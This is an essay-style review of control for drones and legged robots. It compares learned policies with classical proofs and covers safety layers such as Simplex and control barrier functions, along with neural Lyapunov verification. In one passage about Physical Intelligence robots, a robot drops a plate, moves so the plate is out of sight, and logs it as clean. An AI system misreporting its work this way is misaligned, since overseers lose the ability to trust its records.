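A learned policy for flying a drone through gates earns reward for getting closer to the centre of the next gate by any route, loses 10 for a crash and gains 10 for finishing. It passed every gate on the realistic model, even without domain randomisation. Classical optimal control can't optimise such a reward, so it needs a planned trajectory or path to follow. A drone that departs from the plan may then chase a point it can no longer reach. The learned policy performs better but is harder to prove stable, because the usual stability theorems concern settling at a target or following a reference, and it does neither.

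Some of the published performance gap between learned and classical controllers comes from unequal comparisons. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had often optimised the learned policy for the task but tuned the classical controller by hand, sometimes for hovering instead of fast flight. Some also gave the classical controller no information about the upcoming trajectory. Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences for a drone with a fixed arm, and the gap shrank a great deal. The classical controller did better on slow tasks because its error was smaller once the drone had settled, while the learned one did better on agile tasks because it recovered faster from a disturbance. Both controllers were following a given trajectory, so the result doesn't affect Song's finding that dropping the trajectory helps.

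Swift had raced on its developers' own drone and in a hall where they could collect data with a motion-capture system. But at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers built the drones and the track, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the winner, a network with three layers of 64 neurons that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. The humans' crashes helped, since none of the three recorded a finishing time, and the learned drone didn't record one in the final either. But its best time was 16.56 seconds, while two of the human pilots took 19.1 and 19.7 seconds when they raced each other.

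During training, Bahnam and colleagues varied the simulated physics widely, in most cases by 40% or more. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the basic model by more than 30%, yet the drone completed the lap. Supporters of testing can fairly point out that a theorem assuming errors of at most 30% would not have covered this flight. Still, even the team's most reliable network succeeded on only 38 of 43 flights, and the faster ones were generally less reliable.

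Testing has also guided improvements in safety. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once. In simulated four-drone races, policies that ignored other drones had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. Training against a varied population of opponents halved collisions and added only 0.03 seconds to a lap. In five real races against Schaepper, the learned drone completed the full distance every time, while he completed 53% of it on average. When he raced three learned drones, they averaged 92% of the distance and he averaged 58%. Nothing in the system was proven to keep the drones apart. The improvement also faded outside the training conditions. The policy had trained with four drones, and in simulated races with eight it completed only 56% of the distance. The real races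 also relied on motion capture.

The same pattern holds for cars driven at the limit of their tyres' grip. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reviews work on racing and drifting and concludes that reinforcement learning once trailed MPC at these tasks but now outperforms it.

### Learned controllers in products

Racing robots need speed and can tolerate some crashes, but commercial robots have to work all day. Several companies now sell walking robots with learned controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025) grades applications from 0 (simulation only) to 5 (commercial products). It names ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics as companies that use reinforcement learning in production-level four-legged robots. It attributes the maturity of walking to physics that is fairly easy to simulate and to developers' ability to reward every step of progress.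 Picking up and placing varied objects is less mature, and reinforcement learning for city driving was still limited to simulation or closely confined cases.

Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* describes a software release for its four-legged robot, Spot, in unusual detail. Spot used to run dozens of predictive controllers in parallel, each with a different pattern of steps, and use the one with the highest score. It averaged hundreds of hours between falls, but the scoring rule was hard to change because a fix for one kind of fall could cause others. In version 4.0, a learned policy handles the part that was hard to program and works with the existing model-based controller, so Spot no longer needs to run many controllers at once.

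Boston Dynamics trained a policy for its robot Spot in over a million simulations, then checked that it did better in the problem cases without doing worse in hundreds of others. The company next ran the policy on a fleet of test robots that together walk more than 2,000 hours a week, indoors and outdoors. Engineers recreated falls in the simulator where they could, added them to the training or test cases, and retrained the policy. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but gives no new figure. Because Spot still has a model-based controller underneath, its success is evidence for combining the two methods as much as for learning.

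*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports that Spot ran at more than 5.2 metres per second with a learned controller, over three times the default controller's maximum. Part of that gap may reflect caution, since a company has reasons to limit the speed of a robot it sells even if the robot could go faster.

Humanoid robots have moved further from hand-written control. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy trained entirely in simulation, on thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties. The training rewarded human-like movement, low power use and recovery from trips and shoves. Figure then ran the same network on ten real robots without adjusting it for each one. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a learned whole-body controller that replaces 109,504 lines of C++. Figure trained it on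 more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and in simulation.

Figure concedes in its account of its walking policy that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even that is too strong, since training gives no guarantee in simulation either. The evidence for the newer system is also thin. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts for its demonstration, and that the dishes were plastic. A company that asks people to trust its tests has to publish the failures too.

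### Tasks that have no proofs

On the racetrack, a proven controller can do the same work as a learned one, only a little more slowly. Robots that handle objects usually have no such alternative, so the record so far matters more for them. Tedrake writes in his manipulation notes that he knows of no leading system that uses rigorous control theory to design even the low-level feedback for making and breaking contact with objects. A rule requiring proofs would therefore exclude all of these systems, including those without a learned policy.

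If the hand-written alternative to a learned policy also lacks a proof, both need testing, and the choice should depend on which does better. Boston Dynamics says it evaluated its learned policy with the same combination of simulation and robot trials that it used for all its software changes. Hand-written controllers have the advantage that engineers can read and debug them. But engineers could also read Spot's old scoring rule, and they still couldn't easily predict what a change to it would do.

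Tedrake still values proofs, and one of his stated aims is to bring rigorous theory into manipulation. In the same notes, he writes that the best model-based methods have guarantees and robustness far beyond those of learned control, which he calls "far from a technology". He partly blames his own field for the lack of rigorous theory in manipulation, because control theorists chose conservative problems while learning researchers attempted harder ones and found that some were quite easy. On his account, proofs are missing partly because few people have worked on the right problems, so the gap may be temporary.

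Engineers could also simplify the robot's surroundings until the assumptions of existing theorems hold. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, doubts that this works outside factories. In The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine*, an interview from August 2026, he recalls a 1990s plan to make driving easy for computers by putting magnetic sensors along highways. It failed, he says, because of the 1% of cases in which someone steps into the road or rubbish lies in the lane. Progress came when Waymo took its cars onto the messy streets of San Francisco. Levine expects robots that handle objects to progress in the same way, because even a slightly unstructured workplace produces rare events that need the full solution. His argument does not rule out relying on proofs in a fenced factory cell, where the owner controls what the robot encounters.

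### Perception and the proof tools

The robot perceives those rare events through its cameras, which are a separate obstacle to proofs. In his lecture slides on deployable robotics, Tedrake argues that perception is too complex for the existing tools. A proof about the whole feedback loop needs a model of the sensor, which can be a line of arithmetic for a joint sensor but is a photorealistic renderer for a camera.

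The renderer requires a scene as input, so the engineer must also model how objects, materials and lighting vary across the scenes the robot may meet. The rendered image then usually goes through a deep neural network, which is itself hard to analyse. For a kitchen robot, a Lyapunov proof would have to cover every kitchen in which it might work.

A common way round this is to prove the rest of the loop on the assumption that the error in perception is small. The one-number machine from the previous section shows what this achieves. Suppose the controller receives x + e instead of x, where e is the error of perception. Without other disturbances, the loop becomes

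x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7(x(k) + e(k)) = 0.5x(k) − 0.7e(k)

If the camera's error e never exceeds E in size, the machine ends up within 1.4E of its target. An error of at most 0.1 keeps it within 0.14, which is a useful guarantee. But if the camera mistakes a reflection for the target and the error is 5, the bound is 7, and the version with the limited motor can't return from beyond 3.5. The theorem is correct in both cases, but engineers have to supply E. For a camera in a kitchen, they estimate it in practice by taking many pictures and measuring the errors, so the proof depends on a test.

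The same difficulty weakens tests in simulation, since the simulator needs the same renderer and variety of scenes. Trials in real kitchens don't need a model of kitchens, but they cover only the kitchens that the testers visit. Tedrake's argument is therefore mainly a case for testing in the real world. The argument shows that perception is harder to prove things about, but not that it causes more failures. Bahnam and colleagues did, however, trace several of their crashes to overloaded or faulty sensors.

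Levine draws a similar boundary between controls and AI. He sees controls as the problem of moving the robot's own body, and AI as beginning when the robot has to take the outside world into account. Even a spectacular backflip on flat ground is a controls problem, while picking up a coffee cup is an AI problem because the robot has to understand the table, the cup and whatever is in the way. He thinks good control engineering can solve controls problems very well, and he sees hand-designed acrobatics as evidence that a simple control rule for such movements exists.

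Levine describes two mistakes that a stability proof would miss. One of his company's robots was putting away utensils and, when it couldn't open the drawer, put them in the oven next to it. Another was washing plates and keeping a written record of its progress. It dropped a plate on the floor, moved so that the plate was out of sight, and recorded it as clean. Levine doesn't report that either robot lost its balance or control of its arm, so both could have made these mistakes while satisfying every theorem in the previous section.

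### Unnecessary or merely unavailable

An engineer might rely on tests because they think a good record is enough, and would then skip a proof even when it was easy, as for a pendulum with known equations. Another might rely on tests only where no proof is available. The two would disagree about learned controllers once someone found a practical way to prove things about a trained neural network.

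Most of the evidence here supports the view that proofs are unavailable rather than unnecessary. Engineers lack a theory of contact and manageable models of natural scenes, but these gaps don't make a proof worthless. Tedrake clearly takes this view. In his slides, he calls the question of how anyone will know what a deployed learning system can do the "billion dollar question", and he sets the goal of a toolkit for reasoning about uncertainty in the whole loop. The racing results come closer to showing that proofs are unnecessary, but only for an activity in which a crash means losing a drone.

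When the interviewer asked Levine about the safety concerns that very capable robots might raise, he described his company's philosophy as "empirical experimentation", which means putting robots into the world, watching what goes right and wrong, and adjusting. His reason was that the effects of a fast-moving technology are very hard to anticipate. He admitted that this was not a very satisfying answer, and he didn't discuss proofs in the interview.

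When proofs are unavailable, a company could still keep its robot in the laboratory, so the argument for deploying it must also show that tests can supply enough evidence for the harm at stake. Levine provides part of that argument. He points out that a robot arm that drops something fragile does far less damage than a car that hits a person, and that developers can choose tasks, places and hardware for which failures are mild. He expects robots to reach workplaces with trained staff before homes, where he considers safety a much bigger issue. The case for relying on tests is therefore strong for a light arm packing boxes, but weak for a machine that could kill and needs a failure rate of one in a billion, because confirming that rate would take far too many trials.

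### What supporters of testing concede

Even mild failures can make a robot useless if they happen often. Levine says that taking a robot from 95% reliability to practically 100% is "not yet a solved problem". A robot that starts a new task every five minutes and succeeds 95% of the time fails about once every 100 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. Chatbot users can rephrase a question until the answer is right, but much of a robot's value comes from working unattended. Levine expects reinforcement learning on the robot's own experience to close the gap, though he thinks this will require new methods as well as better models.

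In one of his company's longest demonstrations, a robot made espresso for 13 hours. It spilled the coffee grounds a few times and wiped them up with a cloth. However, a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes, including the instructions to clean up. The demonstration is good evidence that the robot can carry out short tasks repeatedly, but not that it could run a coffee bar alone.

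In Automated's July 2026 interview, *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different*, Tedrake concedes that the practical success of machine learning is far ahead of the theory. He says roboticists used to design everything from first principles, but are now "almost like behavioral scientists", who build things they don't fully understand and then probe them to find out what happened. In his example, developers train a walking policy in simulation on stairs, bumps and a handful of other conditions, with randomised physics, and "somehow" the robot can then walk over almost anything. He calls this a huge result and describes walking as "pretty turnkey", though not completely solved.

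Some researchers conclude that nobody needs to understand these systems, and that more data and computing power will keep improving them. Tedrake partly agrees and sees no limit to that improvement yet, but he also wants explanations in case progress stalls. Testers need explanations more immediately, because without knowing why a policy works, they can't tell which untried conditions are safe. Swift's developers warn that its perception can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for example under different lighting, though human pilots handle such changes well. Its 25 races on a single track could not have shown how it would fly after a change in lighting.

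## The case for a proven safety layer around a learned policy

With a safety layer, engineers don't need to know why the learned policy works, because they only have to prove correct the small component that can overrule it. American F-16 fighters have carried such a component since 2014, though it overrules a human pilot rather than a learned policy.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system relied on the aircraft's motion, a terrain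 map and one manoeuvre that its engineers had verified beforehand, so they did not need a theory of why pilots lose consciousness.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Computer scientists call this design the Simplex architecture. Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998, and Lui Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777's flight controls use this design, with a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

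Aviation engineers now call the approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, is mainly for drones and covers any function that lacks the usual design evidence, including machine learning. At each step, an input manager discards impossible sensor readings and checks the rest for consistency. A safety monitor then checks whether the aircraft or the unproven function is getting too close to a limit. If so, a switch replaces the unproven function with a recovery function, which is the backup controller. The monitor may later hand control back.

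The one-number machine from the earlier sections shows why this works. Its state follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and with the motor limited to 0.7, the proven backup controller can recover it only from states between −3.5 and 3.5. Suppose x is 3 and the neural policy commands 0.5. The monitor computes the next state, 4.1, from which the backup could not recover, so the switch applies the backup's command of −0.7 instead, which brings x to 2.9. If the policy had commanded −0.2, the next state would have been 3.4, and the monitor would have accepted the command.

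The monitor checks only whether the backup could still recover after a command, not whether the command is good. Every accepted command leads to a recoverable state, and so does every command from the backup, which proves that x always stays between −3.5 and 3.5, whatever the neural network outputs.

Disturbances shrink the range from which the machine can recover. If an outside push can be as large as 0.1, the machine can recover only up to 3, because 1.2 × 3 − 0.7 + 0.1 = 3. ASTM requires designers to set an outer bound and a trigger threshold inside it, and to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also describes a failure of the safety layer itself, in which the recovery function can't keep the aircraft within the outer bound. Designers must forbid flight in any conditions not covered by both a monitor and a recovery function.

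Developers retrain learned policies often, and the safety layer lets them replace the neural network each time with little change to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the authorities certify the layer and not the function inside it, though the layer has to meet the level of assurance that the function would have needed. ASTM warns, however, against using the layer to make up for a poorly designed policy.

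### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or replaces it. A safety filter instead changes the command by as little as possible, and its usual tool is the control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere. From every safe state, the robot must also have at least one available command that satisfies

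h(x(k+1)) ≥ ρ·h(x(k))

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.98, h can lose at most 2% of its value per step. A robot that starts with a positive h may come closer and closer to zero but never goes below it, so the safe set is forward invariant. To choose each command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ ρ·h(x)

If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter finds the nearest command that does.

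Finding h is the difficult part. The distance to an obstacle is not enough, because a robot can have some distance left and already be moving too fast to stop, like the cart near the end of its track. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually cover only some of the safe states. Another method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes nearly the whole safe set on a grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it impractical for the full state of a walking robot.

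### A braking robot

Consider a robot that drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs v²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m to stop. If d is its distance from the wall, a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/8

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function, with different units, for a car approaching a wall. Full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance at the same rate, so h stays constant. A command that satisfies the condition therefore always exists.

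Suppose the filter runs 100 times a second with ρ = 0.98, and the policy keeps commanding 2 m/s toward the wall. The robot gets 2 cm closer each step, which is 2% of h when h is 1 m. The filter therefore does nothing until the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, then brakes gently at first and gradually harder. A Simplex monitor would not intervene until the robot was about 0.5 m from the wall, and would then brake as hard as possible.

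Hobbs and colleagues prefer filters partly for this smoothness, because abrupt switching back and forth, called chattering, wears out motors and unsettles passengers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), however, lists chattering as a fault of safety filters and recommends Simplex for robots with little computing power. Designers probably have to check for chattering with either method.

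The 0.5 m figure assumes that the robot brakes at once and knows its distance exactly. If the brakes take 0.1 s to act, the robot travels another 0.2 m. If its distance measurement may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, it has to allow for that too, for a total of 1.0 m. At 4 m/s the total is 2.7 m. The proof holds only if these numbers are correct. On a wet floor that halved the braking, the robot would need 1.5 m from 2 m/s, and a filter designed for 1.0 m would let it hit the wall.

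### Safety with incomplete perception

Andrew Singletary, in *The Real Barrier to Trusting Robots* (2025), argues that perception will never be complete, because something can always block a sensor and developers can't eliminate every blind spot. He concludes that control must keep the robot safe despite these gaps. He adds that many supposedly safe limits don't account for what the machine can do. Whether a truck is safe ten feet behind another vehicle, for example, depends on its speed and brakes. Singletary is the co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws Robotics, which sells safety software for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

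The braking example supports part of his argument, since an extra 0.3 m of distance covers an error of known size and the proof still holds. But no fixed allowance covers a glass door that the camera misses altogether. The filter would compute a large h and let the robot drive into the door. The robot could treat every space as occupied until its sensors confirm that it's empty, but then it would have to slow down at every corner.

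Singletary accepts that such caution slows the robot. He says the industry usually assumes that every detected point is moving towards the robot at top speed, because sensors have trouble telling walls from people. If someone could be approaching at 1.5 m/s, they would cover 0.9 m in the 0.6 s the robot needs to stop, so the clear distance it needs rises from 1.0 m to 1.9 m. With only 1 m clear ahead, the robot would have to stay below about 0.93 m/s, even if the obstacle was a wall.

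He proposes estimating a range of possible speeds for each object and narrowing it as the robot watches. This would let robots move faster near walls, though he gives no measurements. It would also make the guarantee depend on perception again, because the proof fails if an object's true speed is outside the estimated range.

### Training with the filter and running without it

Filters can also help during training. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) corrected a policy's unsafe actions in simulation and reduced its reward whenever the filter intervened. The filter used a simplified model in which the policy chooses a velocity directly. The safety condition is then linear in the command, so a one-line formula replaces the optimisation and the filter is fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once.

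The first test of the method used a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles in a flat world. The table gives the success rates over 1,000 random worlds.

| Used in training | With the filter at run time | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. Training with only the penalty gave 91.9% success without a filter, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the success in that condition. Adding the filter to training helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, where it raised success from 87.6% to 91.7%.

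Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them without a filter because noisy state estimates make one hard to run on a real robot. The robot walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms could not climb. *DODGER* (2026) uses a related method, and its humanoid avoided several moving obstacles, also without a filter.

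A safety filter ensures that every command satisfies the barrier condition, at least in the simplified model. Without it, the policy has only a learned tendency to choose safe actions, and nothing stops it from taking an unsafe one in an unfamiliar situation. In the flat world, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. A robot trained this way needs the same testing as any other learned policy.

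### Results on real robots in 2026

Some of the best hardware results of 2026 come from filters that run on the robot but have no proof of safety. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski et al., 2026) added one to a learned walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative footholds and sends the policy safer ones. The robot walked through clutter by stepping into gaps between objects, and it completed all of its hardware runs.

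In simulation, this filter led to fewer collisions than a barrier function and a reachability method, both of which modeled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle and so ignored its legs. More computation didn't always help. When Shirwatkar and colleagues doubled the search rounds from three to six, the time steps in contact with an obstacle rose from about 29 to 46, because the robot had moved on before the new plan arrived. They acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. It also needs to know the obstacles' positions in advance, and on the real robot it ran on an external computer connected by a cable.

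*FAITH* (2026) does use live perception, and its learned filter kept a G1 humanoid clear of boxes that the robot detected with a laser scanner. But the filter has no formal guarantee either, and the hardware demonstrations produced no collision statistics. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) set up a fairer comparison, with ten fixed arrangements of robot, goal and obstacle in which an unfiltered G1 is expected to hit a bin. Even if the filtered robot passed all ten trials, its failure probability could still be as high as 26%, by the formula for repeated trials given earlier.

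For these walking robots, then, a proven safety layer is still a goal. Their filters may well prevent collisions, but the evidence for that comes from trials. The filter is a second unproven component alongside the policy, and it can help if the two fail in different situations.

### What the layer depends on

A learned policy can work directly from camera images, but the formula for h needs the state. If the error in the state estimate exceeds the allowance, the filter may pass a dangerous command or block a safe one. One response is to extend the safety layer to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea by pairing learned perception with a simpler safety component. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a camera-based filter to imitate one that had access to information the robot lacks. This filter needs no explicit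 state estimate, but it is another neural network that needs testing.

Errors in the model of the robot's motion are easier to handle, because designers can add a margin to the barrier condition. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) did this for a simulated humanoid whose physics differed from the model. The filter prevented two collisions that occurred without it, in which the robot's hand went more than 5 cm into its torso and its feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) instead put the proven component underneath the policy, where an adaptive controller corrects for disturbances and model errors so that the machine behaves much as the policy's training assumed. They prove a bound on the remaining deviation, but have tested the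 method only in numerical experiments.

The backup controller must also be safe. A car can brake to a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear air. A robot balancing on two legs is harder to make safe, because it may fall if it stops in mid-stride. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup controller doesn't need its own proof if the system checks its plans as it runs. If a new plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Designers still have to identify states where the machine can stay safely, like the terminal set in model predictive control, because the stored plan must end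 in one.

Distance, speed, force and joint angle limits are easy to write as formulas, but some harms are not. Levine's robot that put utensils in the oven could have done so without exceeding any of these limits. A filter could have kept its arm from striking the oven door, but had no variable for whether utensils belong in an oven. Defenders of safety layers can reply that the layer only has to prevent injuries, and that tests can deal with the remaining mistakes. This is reasonable for misplaced utensils, but less so for a robot that hands someone the wrong medicine, which is dangerous even if the robot moves safely.

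A layer that intervenes too often makes the robot slow, and people may switch it off. To avoid this, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. Such precise timing requires an accurate model of how the aircraft will respond, and few robots have models as good as an F-16's.

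The slowness also depends on how soon the policy gets control back. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) return control to the neural policy when it is safe and retrain the policy on the situations in which it failed. The backup should then step in less often. The proof still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned.

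## Whether learned policies can be proved safe

A safety layer does not prove that the policy inside it is stable or safe. Most of the dispute would end if engineers could prove this about the trained neural network, for robots as complex as those already on sale, because a learned policy would then have the same kind of theorem as a classical one. Lyapunov's condition requires the energy-like function V to fall at every state in a region. This is hard to check because a region contains infinitely many states and the network may fail at any of them.

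### Training for a proof

Researchers usually train a new policy together with a second network that serves as V, and seldom prove anything about a policy trained for another purpose. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao alternated between a learner, which adjusted the networks, and a falsifier, which looked for counterexamples, or states where V fails to fall. The learner then trained on those states. The loop ended when the falsifier showed that no counterexample remained, which amounts to a proof.

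Current methods follow the same plan but separate the quick search from the proof. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a search that starts from a large batch of states and moves each one towards a violation. Once the search stops finding violations, a slower program called the verifier checks the whole region. Some conditions can hold by design, which leaves the verifier less to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that keep V positive away from the target whatever happens in training.

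A network can pass the search and still be hard to verify. Li and colleagues therefore recommend certified training, which makes the verifier's bounds part of the training objective. The program divides the region into boxes, computes the worst case that the verifier can't yet rule out in each box, and adjusts the networks to improve it. For a simplified drone, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. A company that already sells a walking robot would probably have to retrain its policy to benefit from these methods.

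### How the verifier works

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. It takes a function F and a box (a range for each input) and tries to prove that F is positive throughout the box. F can combine the policy, the robot's equations and V, as long as it uses only supported operations, such as addition, multiplication, sines and the usual parts of neural networks.

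A region of attraction is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues rewrite the Lyapunov condition. Let g(x) be the next state under the policy. At every state x in the box, at least one of these two lines must hold:

V(x) ≥ ρ

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is in the box

The first line exempts states outside the region the engineer is claiming. At all other states, V must fall by at least the fraction κ and the robot must stay in the box. If the check succeeds, every starting state in the box with V below ρ leads to the target.

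The verifier begins with the quick search, because a single counterexample settles the question. If it finds none, it replaces each operation with two linear functions, one never above the operation and one never below it. Most networks in this work use an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the input to a ReLU has the same sign throughout the box, a single line describes the ReLU exactly, but otherwise there is a gap between the two lines.

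The verifier then works backwards from F to the state, replacing each operation with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line if increasing the operation's output raises F, and the upper line if increasing it lowers F. The result is a linear function of the state that is never above F in the box. Its minimum over the box is at a corner, so it is easy to compute. If that minimum is positive, F is positive everywhere in the box.

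If the value is negative, either F is negative somewhere in the box or the lines were too loose. The verifier then cuts the box in two and checks each half, where the lines fit better. It keeps splitting boxes until it has proved every one, found a counterexample or run out of time. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The one-number machine from earlier sections follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). Suppose training has produced the following policy for positive x, and its mirror image for negative x:

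u = −0.7x + 0.7·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.7·ReLU(x − 2)

The push grows until x is 1, stays level until 2, and then grows again. It never carries the machine past the target, so V can simply be the distance x. The amount by which V falls in one step is

F(x) = x(k) − x(k+1) = 0.5x − 0.7·ReLU(x − 1) + 0.7·ReLU(x − 2)

The task is to prove that F is positive for every x from 0.5 to 5.5. Over this range, x − 1 runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so the first ReLU needs a line. It lowers F, which calls for an upper line, and the line joining its two end values is 0.9x − 0.45. The second ReLU raises F and needs a lower line, for which zero is a valid choice. Substituting both gives

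F(x) ≥ 0.5x − 0.7(0.9x − 0.45) = 0.315 − 0.13x

At x = 5.5 this bound is −0.4, so the result is inconclusive. The verifier splits the range at x = 3. From 0.5 to 3, the upper line for the first ReLU becomes 0.8x − 0.4, and the bound becomes 0.28 − 0.06x, which is at least 0.10. From 3 to 5.5, both ReLUs have positive inputs, so F is exactly 0.5x − 0.7, which is at least 0.8. Both halves pass, which completes the proof for this range.

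A better line would have made the split unnecessary. Any line through a ReLU's kink with a slope between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. With slope 0.2 for the second ReLU, the bound over the full range is 0.035 + 0.01x, which is positive throughout. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to these slopes, which the verifier tunes automatically.

Tracking lines also works better than tracking ranges, because lines keep the connection between each state and the next. If the current state is between 3 and 5.5, the next state is between 2.2 and 3.45. A program that tracked only these two ranges would have to allow for a step from 3 to 3.45, which the machine never takes.

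Below 0.5, both ReLUs are zero and the policy is the old rule u = −0.7x, so the earlier algebra completes the proof. Verifiers must handle the region near the target differently, such as by allowing a small tolerance, because the decrease in V approaches zero there.

Removing the last term of the policy gives the earlier controller with the limited motor. The verifier would then find a starting point where that controller fails, such as x = 4, from which the machine moves to x = 4.1.

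### What researchers have verified

In the 2020s the planar quadrotor, a drone simplified to move in a vertical plane, became the standard demonstration. Its state has six variables: two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. In *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback* (2024), Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai, Tedrake and others also proved stability for policies that observe only part of the state and use a second network to estimate the rest.

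The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN turned the planar quadrotor into a benchmark for the annual neural network verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In each case, a tool must determine whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a randomly chosen ring around the target, where V lies between two values. Alpha-beta-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. No other tool proved any case. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, so the time limit averaged at most four and a half minutes per case, on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

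The tools are improving quickly. The alpha-beta-CROWN team reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that a new way of discarding parts of boxes cut the time for Lyapunov problems by more than half. An older benchmark contains 186 questions about networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original researchers' runs took seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered every question within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

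Network size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Alpha-beta-CROWN also proved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But each proof covers only small changes to one picture, whereas a Lyapunov proof has to cover every state from which the robot might start.

The regions in the quadrotor work are small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers a planar quadrotor within 0.4 metres of its target horizontally and 0.3 metres vertically, tilted by at most 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and moving sideways at up to 0.9 m/s. The wind may change the quadrotor's sideways acceleration by at most 0.003 m/s², about 0.03% of gravity. A proof over this region would suit a drone hovering in a still room, but not the racing drones described earlier, which fly at up to 108 km/h (30 m/s).

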